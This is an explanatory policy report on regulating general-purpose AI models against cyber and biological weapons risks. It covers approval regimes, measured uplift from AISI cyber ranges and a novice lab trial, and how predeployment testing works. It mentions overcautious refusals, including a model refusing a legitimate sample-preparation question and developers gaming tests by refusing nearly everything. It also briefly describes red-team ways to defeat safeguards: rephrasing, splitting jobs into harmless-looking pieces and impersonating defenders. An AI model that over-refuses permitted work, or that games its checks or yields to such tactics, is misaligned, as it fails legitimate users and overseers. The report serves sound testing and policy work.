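# Regulating general-purpose AI models against cyber and biological weapons risks without banning them

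## What it means to regulate the model itself

A general-purpose AI model is software that can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a letter, summarising a contract, explaining how a protein folds or finding mistakes in a program. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models at great expense, then build them, or let others build them, into chatbots, coding tools and many other products. Governments worry that the models could also help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. A model that can help protect a hospital's network may also be able to help someone break into it, and a model that is useful to a vaccine laboratory may be useful to a person who wants to make a pathogen more dangerous.

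A model-layer rule is a legal duty attached to a model and its developer, rather than to a particular application, user or physical material. It may require the developer to test the model before release, set a standard the model must meet, limit who gets access, or let an authority withdraw a model already in use. Such rules fall between two simpler policies: banning the most capable models outright, and addressing harm only after developers have released whatever they like.

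### The model, the product and the people around it

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines general-purpose models broadly. As the European Commission quotes the definition, such a model "displays significant generality", competently performs "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many downstream systems. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Each law sets its own threshold, and a model above it is a covered model under that law.

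At the end of training, the developer has a very large file of numbers called weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, describes them as parameters that scale the signals passing between the neurons of a neural network. Training adjusts these numbers over months, on thousands of chips, until the outputs are good. The model's knowledge of chemistry or network protocols is spread across the weights, so an engineer cannot simply delete a section on nerve agents.

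A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let customers send requests to the model, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Or it can publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter. *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the EU AI Act, says that legislators should set models apart from AI systems, and the Act treats APIs and direct downloads alike as ways of putting a model on the market. The two methods differ greatly in how well the developer can limit misuse. A developer that serves the model from its own machines can monitor requests, refuse some of them, close accounts or shut the model down, but no developer can do any of this to a copy that someone has downloaded.

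A product is distinct from the model it runs on. ChatGPT is a product, and in early 2023 it ran on the model GPT-3.5. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that "AI model" and "AI system" lack clear and consistent definitions. The paper proposes that a model is the trained parameters and the architecture (the design that determines how the parameters work together), while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Typically, the developer trains the model, a second company builds it into a product, and the user types the request.

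Who is responsible for a harm can depend on where the line is drawn between a model and the applications built on it. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added some disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that the data may already have been embedded in the model, which the disclosures did not change. In China, a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It attributed the fault to them and not to the underlying model, because the app's own components had led the model to produce the material.

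Dangerous capabilities raise a similar problem. The capability is in the weights, but many of the safeguards (filters on requests and answers, checks on who the user is) are in the system around them. Testing the bare model therefore measures something different from testing the finished product, and a statute that refers only to "the model" leaves unclear which one it covers.

### Where the law can act

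*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that computing power is a good target for government regulation because so few companies make the equipment. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three suppliers worldwide, whereas each of the sensitive nuclear goods under international export control has between 6 and 59. The United States already uses this approach by restricting chip sales to China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Chip controls are imprecise, though, because the same chips can train models for hospitals or for criminals. Belfield also concedes that his scheme would lose much of its appeal if progress stopped depending on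 ever larger training runs.

Criminal law already covers the user, at the far end of the chain. Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime, and so is making a biological weapon. But criminal law acts after the crime and on people the police can find, so it is of limited use when the offender is a foreign intelligence service or the harm is an epidemic.

Legislators can also regulate how AI is used. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system with a material effect on people's access to jobs, credit, health care and the like. On their reading, a small firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an assessment of the platform's algorithm. Rules on uses apply to a very large number of people, most of them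 harmless, and lawmakers have to foresee the uses. Such rules also do little to stop deliberate misuse, because attackers will not comply with them.

Regulators can also act at chokepoints outside AI. A would-be bioterrorist needs materials and a laboratory as well as advice. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) argued that since search engines and public libraries also provide the relevant information, regulators might do better to restrict the materials than to register language models. That argument was based on the models of 2023, and it weakens to the extent that newer models give help that a library cannot. It has no close counterpart in cybersecurity, because attackers need no controlled materials. The nearest equivalent is to fix vulnerable software before anyone exploits it.

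The model lies in the middle of this chain, so a decision about it affects every later use, harmless or harmful. That reach makes the model an attractive place to regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, against the hundreds of millions of people who may use what they make, and those few firms know far more about their models than a bank or a clinic ever will. The same reach also makes regulatory mistakes dangerous, because wrongly holding a model back keeps it from hospitals as well as attackers, and wrongly clearing one makes it available to both.

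Ball and Ramakrishnan would still have the law cover companies rather than models, for instance any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and look at everything those companies do. A developer could have one very capable model that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker one that has it. Neither would look alarming in a test, because the risk comes from using them together. Developers can also make a model more capable without changing its weights, by surrounding it with other software or giving it more computing time to work on an answer. This is a good objection to testing a model once, in isolation, and stopping there, but a much weaker one to model-layer rules in general. Ball and Ramakrishnan's own scheme leaves room for requirements about models, and however a statute selects companies, someone still has to decide whether to release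 a particular model, in what form, and to whom.

### One ability, two uses

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model called Ferret, which writes emails, tutors schoolchildren, and is also excellent at finding flaws in software. (CSIS records that Anthropic's Mythos, a real model that the company released to a restricted group in April 2026, could reportedly identify thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own.) A hospital's security team gives Ferret the code of its patient records system. Ferret finds a place where the program accepts more data than it has room for, and proves the flaw is real by writing a short input that crashes the program. The team repairs the code. A criminal gang that has obtained the same code makes the same request, gets the same answer, and uses the short input as the starting point for a break-in.

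The two jobs are the same up to that last step. An ability is called dual-use when it serves both harmful and harmless purposes. If the developer trains Ferret to be worse at finding flaws, both the gang and the hospital lose a tool. The two uses differ in who is asking, whether they have any right to examine that software, and what they do with the result. None of that is in the model's weights, so no test of the model alone will find it.

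Guha and colleagues cite a starker case from chemistry, in which researchers set a drug-discovery model to look for molecules toxic to humans. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons. Designing a molecule is far from making one, and a rule for general-purpose models would have missed this small, specialised one. But knowing how to make a safe drug includes knowing what poisons people, so it is hard to see how anyone could build a useful drug-discovery model without that knowledge.

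Legitimate and harmful requests overlap only partly. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for ransomware aimed at a named hospital, so a developer can train its model to refuse. Most requests about software flaws or pathogens are harder to classify because they could serve either purpose.

A model's generality also makes it harder to regulate. A car regulator can design a crash test because it knows what cars are for and how they collide. Guha and colleagues observe that a general-purpose model is "taskless", meaning that nobody built it for one application, so nobody can say in advance what safe performance in use would look like. This is a strong argument against trying to certify a model as safe in every respect, but a weaker one against regulating only cyber and biological weapons risks, because testers then need to measure only a few dangerous abilities and the safeguards around them.

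### From disclosure to a ban

The controls a legislature could place on Ferret range from light to heavy, and they differ mainly in who can stop its release.

Under a disclosure law, a developer must publish a document explaining which severe risks it looks for and what it does about them, but it alone decides whether and when to release its model. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, are essentially disclosure laws. Both the public and criminals may learn from these disclosures that a model is good at finding software flaws.

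In an audit, an outsider checks whether the developer did what it promised. CSIS notes that Illinois's S.B. 315 requires outside evaluation, while California only requires developers to disclose whether they used it. An auditor who finds that the company skipped half its tests can embarrass it and perhaps expose it to a penalty, but the company can still sell Ferret.

Mandatory testing examines the model rather than the company's paperwork, and it happens before release. Testers would give Ferret software with flaws they know about, count how many it finds and can exploit, and then try to jailbreak it, or prompt it in ways that get past its safeguards. The United States has a voluntary version under Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, which provides for government access to frontier models for up to 30 days. If the law requires testing but doesn't require the model to pass, the developer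 can release Ferret despite an alarming result.

Conditional approval requires a model to pass an authority's review before release. The authority applies an approval criterion, a stated standard that determines whether the model may be released and on what conditions. Lawyers call such a requirement preclearance. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill along these lines, the American AI Security Act of November 2026. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a covered model, with a possible 30 more, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing it. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. For Ferret, the authority might allow everyone to use the email writer and the tutor but restrict the flaw-finding to vetted hospitals, software makers and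 security firms. The law could then treat the hospital and the gang differently, which it could not do with a simple yes-or-no decision.

Guha and colleagues define a licence as permission to do something the law otherwise prohibits, which the government grants after real deliberation; registration is closer to a formality. Releasing Ferret without a licence would be unlawful even if Ferret were harmless. Governments can also license the company. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework and not yet a bill, would require AI companies to hold a public charter and have it reapproved every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Critics of approval before release argue that established firms can absorb the compliance costs much more easily than startups can; *White House AI Vetting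 Proposal Is Bad Policy*, published by the free-market think tank AEI, makes this argument.

A ban forbids the company from releasing Ferret, or even from training it, under any conditions. Neither the gang nor the hospital can then use the model, and the flaw in the patient records system remains for anyone who finds it by other means.

A law's label is a poor guide to what kind of regulation it is. In American pesticide "registration", regulators weigh costs and benefits in detail, and Guha and colleagues class it as effectively a licence. Some proposals also combine steps. A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would require testing and outside evaluation but no preclearance, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed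 a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

American policy began with proposals for strict regulation, shifted toward lighter rules, and has recently begun to move back. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed licensing to the Senate, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley drew up a plan for an independent body to grant the licences. No federal licensing law followed. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, a demanding bill whose original text included a shutdown requirement. The lighter disclosure laws followed in 2025, while the Trump administration campaigned against state regulation, whether strict or light. After Mythos appeared, the White House briefly considered a government review before release, but settled in June 2026 for the voluntary order. By September Senate negotiators had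 a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and at the start of December, Lau and colleagues wrote, it was still unclear what they would do about AI.

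## How much AI models help with cyberattacks and biological weapons

All of these controls have drawbacks, and they are justified only if the models give real help to people who mean harm. This help is usually called uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than without one. Estimates range from no gain to a fourfold gain, partly because researchers have measured different things under that name.

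### What counts as uplift

A model's uplift is how much it raises someone's chance of completing one step of an attack. It can be measured as the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ or the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀, where *p*₁ is the chance of success with the model and *p*₀ is the chance without it. The two measures can give very different impressions. A model that raises a novice's chance from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 has tripled it, but 997 of every 1,000 novices would still fail. How worrying that is depends on how many people try and how much harm a single success would do.

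Neither figure means much unless "without the model" is defined. It could mean having a search engine, last year's model or an expert's help. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve AI companies' policies and shows how much their baselines differ. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so its model may not reach the threshold if a rival's already gives the same help.

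How much a model helps also depends on who is using it. A novice has the most to learn but will struggle to spot a wrong answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A state weapons programme already employs experts, so a model mostly saves it time. Because the same model could be dangerous in one group's hands and useless to another, it helps to assess each group separately, and Microsoft's policy distinguishes between low-skilled actors, people with a general science education and PhD-level experts.

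The danger also depends on which step of an attack the model helps with, so a high score on an easy step is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. For example, a group might have chances of 90%, 90%, 10% and 50% of completing the four steps of an attack. If the steps are independent, the group succeeds about 4% of the time. A model that makes the first step certain raises this only to 4.5%, while a model that raises the chance of completing the third step from 10% to 20% doubles it.

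Most tests of AI models measure capability, meaning what the model itself can do, rather than uplift, meaning how much it improves what people can do. *BioTIER* (2026) sorts evaluations in biology into tests of knowledge, tests of applied research tasks, and studies that compare how people perform with and without a model. Only these comparison studies measure uplift directly. In cybersecurity, nearly all the public evidence comes from tests of capability.

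### Cyberattacks

Much of that evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often gets access to models before their release. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and instructs models to break in. One range, The Last Ones, involves 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

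Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, the difference could easily be luck. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had never completed it, so a model can evidently become more dangerous while keeping the same name.

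The models started with access to both networks, faced no active defenders and were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say whether well-defended ones were at risk.

AISI also tracks the length of hacking task that AI models can complete. It gives them self-contained problems, estimates how long each would take a human expert (it timed people on more than a third of them), and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months, which is almost a threefold increase in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was the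 start of a faster trend, because only six of its problems take an expert eight hours or more and the two models solved nearly all of them. It also capped the amount of text a model could process on each problem, so the results understate what the models can do.

By the end of the year, two models had solved a harder test than these ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had spent five months building it with an American security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI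 had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models received only an objective. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

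The test conditions limit what this result shows about real attacks. AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off. The network had automated protection but no human security team, one of the standard Windows defences was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the most recent patches. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be inaccessible at the start. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warning against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The missing security team is probably the most important gap, because an intruder is less likely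 to go unnoticed for fifteen hours when people are monitoring the network. A small hospital, however, may have nobody doing that at night.

Help Net Security points out that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But if a model can do the whole job from a one-line objective, an unskilled person who gets it running has roughly the same chance of success as the model, up from almost none. A skilled gang could already do much of this work, but at $168 a run it could do it for less money and try many networks at once. Both would still have to get past the developer's safeguards, find an initial way into a real network and evade any defenders. The models therefore probably help a lot with this part of an attack, but nobody has measured how much they help with a complete attack on a real target.

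Under its safety policy, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it brings a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. A Critical rating requires safeguards even during development. In September 2026, in a post called *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and Diario TI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra now has the same rating. OpenAI is judging its own product and has mixed motives, since the rating commits it to extra work but also advertises a very powerful model. AISI's later results are at least consistent with the Critical rating for cybersecurity.

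Evidence from actual crimes is more limited. The Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department have recently suffered AI-assisted attacks, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). "AI-assisted" can describe anything from a better-written phishing email to an attack that a model ran from start to finish, so these cases show that attackers use AI but not how much it helped them.

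### Biological weapons

No one can responsibly run the biological equivalent of Zero Energy, so researchers use harmless stand-ins. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far. The trial gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally stop dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

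The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people (5.2%) did so in the group with AI models, compared with five (6.6%) in the group with only the internet. So few people finished that we can conclude little from the comparison. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of roughly 19% and 40%. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

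The researchers therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, after the fact, and estimated that AI help multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, though the best guess is a modest benefit. The group with models also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. Participants in both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

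The trial used models from mid-2025, which are old by the standards of late 2026. It also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

One possible explanation for why the models helped so little is that the work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and struggle to put into words, such as how to keep a sample sterile or recognise sick cells by eye. If that is the obstacle, better models may change little. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reaches a different view from the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, which show that the models often gave wrong advice. In the task it examines, participants first had to choose the right materials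 and method, which takes no manual skill. Of the 77 people with AI models, 60 got as far as requesting materials, but only 29 ended up with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

On this reading, of the people with a correct plan, as many as 41% (12 of 29) succeeded at the laboratory work, so it was less of a barrier than it had seemed. That figure is probably too high for novices in general, because those who found the right plan were likely to be more capable. The more important finding is that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. This removes one cause of failure, but only another trial could show whether novices with a 2026 model would succeed.

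Studies of AI models' help with biological tasks have found very different results on a computer than in the laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the studies with human participants since 2023 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The controlled trials it lists from 2024 found no significant help from the models of that time. A later trial found that people scored 1.7 times as well with Anthropic's Sonnet 4, and 2.5 times as well with its stronger Opus 4. In a 2026 study, 57 novices worked through biological problems on a computer, and those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. The tasks changed from study to study, so the results don't form a smooth trend, but the measured help has clearly increased. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds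 that AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, have beaten the median expert at some design and laboratory automation tasks.

The main disagreement is over how far such gains carry over into the laboratory. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest ways of misusing biology need only basic laboratory skills, and that security experts rely too heavily on attackers lacking them. Like Rodriguez, they write for SecureBio, a biological security organisation, and they draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. But in the one large trial, about 95% of novices failed with or without AI, even though somebody else had stocked the laboratory for them. The argument and the trial result could both be right if basic skills can be taught but most beginners need more than eight weeks to learn them.

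A new trial with current models would help settle this, but nobody appears to have published one as of early December 2026. In November, OpenAI released a related test of whether AI agents can interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks (*Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*), but it involves no novices. The AI company Reflection writes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

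Developers have had to decide without such evidence. Anthropic has used two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. As worded in late 2025, a model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use such weapons, and the higher one if it can substantially advance the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. In the system cards published with its 2026 models, Anthropic treated the lower threshold as reached and the higher one as not reached. In the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it described the higher threshold as concerning novel weapons. It judged that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but did not say that the model had reached the higher threshold.

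Anthropic's conclusion and the trial don't necessarily contradict each other, because they concern different models and partly different people. Anthropic was assessing the models of 2026, and its remark about Mythos 5 concerned attackers with resources, whereas Hong and colleagues studied beginners using models from a year earlier. Anthropic was also making a judgement about risk, and a cautious company can reasonably act before a trial reaches statistical significance.

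There is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. This is less reassuring about the future than about the past, because the most capable models are only months old and a single case could be catastrophic.

### When the same help is available elsewhere

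Reflection's report also describes a small trial that the company ran before releasing its model Beam. Novices each wrote a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, some using Beam and others using Kimi K3, a model that anyone could already get. Graders checked each plan for 14 features it would need to work, and the people with Beam scored lower. The trial was too small for statistical significance, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Even if the result is correct, it is hard to say whether Beam provides uplift.

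Reflection's model may provide a great deal of uplift over the tools of 2021, which OpenAI uses as its baseline, but it doesn't provide significant uplift over Kimi K3. If a law required developers to limit "significant uplift" without naming the baseline, Reflection and its regulator could reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

Reflection's choice is sensible. A regulator who holds Beam back hardly slows an attacker who can use Kimi K3 instead, and honest users lose a tool. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) gives a small example. The researcher who wrote it and a colleague asked several models about a method for preparing samples when diagnosing infections. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, answered, and the colleague, an expert in the field, gave each model's best run 85%. This was one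 question with one judge. Still, the refusal delayed the researcher and would not have kept that knowledge from an attacker, who could have asked either open-weight model.

If every developer compares its new model only with the best model already available, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose each new model makes an attacker 20% more likely to succeed than the previous best model did, and a regulator considers 20% tolerable. After ten such releases, the attacker's chance of success is about 6.2 times what it was at the start (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2), even though no one approved an increase of more than 20%. A fixed baseline such as 2021 prevents this, but almost every model will eventually exceed it, and the test will then no longer distinguish between them.

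It also matters whether developers can withdraw the help that existing models give attackers. If a rival still controls an equally capable model, that model's availability today is a poor reason to release another. A sensible baseline for judging a single release would therefore count only the help attackers could still get if every developer that still controls its model behaved responsibly. The regulator would also need the fixed baseline to measure how much the total help available to attackers had risen.

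In cyberattack capability, open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, which stay on their developers' servers. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The NCSC's Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Zero Energy results during 2027, according to Diario TI. The uplift from a closed frontier model is therefore real but temporary, and a baseline used to measure it may be out of date in about six months. Governments have begun to track these changes themselves, as indicated by the title of NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which refers to AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI.

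### Why cyber and biology may need different rules

The value of a few months' delay depends on what people can do with the time. In cybersecurity they can do a lot, because attackers can't use a flaw once someone has fixed it. In August 2025, AI systems competed to find and repair software flaws in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at about $152 per task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. The systems used much weaker models than today's. If the developer of the imaginary model Ferret gives it to software makers and hospitals first, the criminal gang that gets it later will find fewer flaws.

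A head start for defenders helps only if organisations install the patches. The NCSC now advises them to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to disconnect old systems that they cannot patch or monitor. Many fall far short of that standard. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations open to AI that exploits longstanding weaknesses, and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. A hospital gains little from a head start if its scanner runs on software that the maker abandoned ten years ago. If an attack on that hospital delays urgent treatment, some of the harm to patients is as permanent as harm from a biological virus.

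Defenders have a much weaker advantage in biology. Vaccines and drugs take time to develop, test and make, and an epidemic spreads in the meantime. AI should speed this work up. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to pursue medical research and prevent misuse, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. But nobody can finish this work in the few months before open-weight models catch up, whereas a software company can sometimes fix its vulnerabilities in that time. Withdrawing a model also won't stop a contagious pathogen it helped to make once that pathogen is spreading.

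A biological attacker faces obstacles that a hacker doesn't, because the attack requires physical work. When scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialised AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, only 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked, even though they were professionals with full facilities, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*. The need for physical materials also gives governments another place to intervene, as Guha and colleagues argued. The United States has recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. These barriers make an attempt less likely to succeed, but they don't limit the damage if one does.

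Mistakes therefore have different consequences in cybersecurity and biology. Wrongly holding back a model that is good at finding software flaws hurts a very large number of defenders. Far fewer people have a legitimate need for detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so strict limits on such help do less harm, provided that the filters don't also catch ordinary biology, as they did in bede.im's case. Wrongly releasing the cyber model could be extremely expensive, and people could die, but defenders can respond and recover. Wrongly releasing a model that gives detailed help with dangerous pathogens is less likely to lead to any harm, but the worst outcome is far worse. This points towards early access for defenders and temporary restrictions in cybersecurity, and towards lasting restrictions on a small set of requests in biology.

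Uplift can also be measured faster in cybersecurity than in biology. AISI can run Zero Energy in a day or two for a few hundred dollars and repeat it for each new model. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks and 153 volunteers, and by the time they published, in February 2026, the companies had released better models. A rule that restricts a model only after someone has proved significant uplift could therefore work in cybersecurity, but in biology it would allow almost every model to be released before the results came in. If the law instead required developers to prove that their models give no significant biological uplift, hardly any model could pass, because even the largest trial to date could not rule out that AI had doubled a novice's chances of success.

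## Testing a model before release

Predeployment testing measures a model's dangerous capabilities and the strength of its safeguards before the developer releases it. AISI's simulated networks provide part of such a test. The rest is finding out whether an attacker could access the model's capabilities and writing up the results so that whoever decides on the release can use them.

### From a threat to a report

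Testers of the imaginary model Ferret first have to define the threat they are testing for, including who the attacker is, what he wants to do and what he could already do without Ferret. "Ferret could help hackers" is too vague to test. If the threat is instead "A criminal gang with ordinary skills uses Ferret to take over a regional hospital's network within a week", the testers can build a network patched about as badly as a real hospital's and set a time limit. If the attacker were a foreign intelligence service, which already has experts, they would need a much harder target.

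The testers then need a version of Ferret with its safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses to write attack code will score close to zero on a hacking test, even if it is able to write that code. The testers want to know what the model could help someone do if that person later found a jailbreak or stole the weights. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give such versions to American government testers.

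Testers with an ordinary API account can only send requests and read the answers. Those with deeper access can also read the model's intermediate reasoning, examine earlier checkpoints, or train the model a little further to see what it can do.

Testers use their access to the model for elicitation, which means trying to draw out everything the model can do. A model that fails on a one-line instruction may succeed when it has a tool for running code, somewhere to keep notes, more computing time, or twenty attempts instead of one. Attackers will try all of these, and they have no deadline. If testers put too little effort into elicitation, a dangerous model will appear safe.

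Ferret's testers then choose tasks, perhaps starting with forty programs that contain known flaws and moving on to whole networks. They also need a baseline. If Ferret takes over the hospital network in nine hours, they need to know whether a skilled person would take five hours or five weeks, and whether the gang could have done it with last year's model. Paying experts to attempt the tasks is expensive, so AISI estimates many of its human baselines. In biology, a control group can serve as the baseline, as in Hong and colleagues' trial.

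A score can be misleading if nobody checks how the model got it. In Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so they miss a serious mistake along the way. In a hacking test, the tester might record a success when the model only found the answer on the test server, or a failure when it took over the network but reported the result in the wrong format.

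The testers then restore the safeguards and try to defeat them. They rephrase forbidden requests, split a job into pieces that look harmless, or pretend to be the hospital's security team. How much work this takes is more informative than whether it ever succeeds. A jailbreak that takes an expert two hundred hours is a much smaller problem than one that anyone can copy from a forum. The testers should also send legitimate requests from hospitals and count how many the model wrongly refuses. Otherwise, a developer could pass by making its model refuse nearly everything.

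A release decision requires both the capability test and this test of the finished product. If Ferret could do little harm even without safeguards, weak ones would be tolerable, but if it could take over hospital networks, preventing that would depend heavily on the safeguards. For an open-weight model, the test of the finished product loses most of its value, since anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the developer's filters and train away the refusals.

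Finally, the testers write a report. It should identify the exact checkpoint tested, because a later one may be more capable, as happened with Mythos Preview. It should also give the number of attempts, the tools and computing budget, and anything the testers had no time to try. The full version goes to the developer and the authority. A public version can include everything except the working attacks.

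### Who does the testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, is the main civilian tester in the United States. It announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

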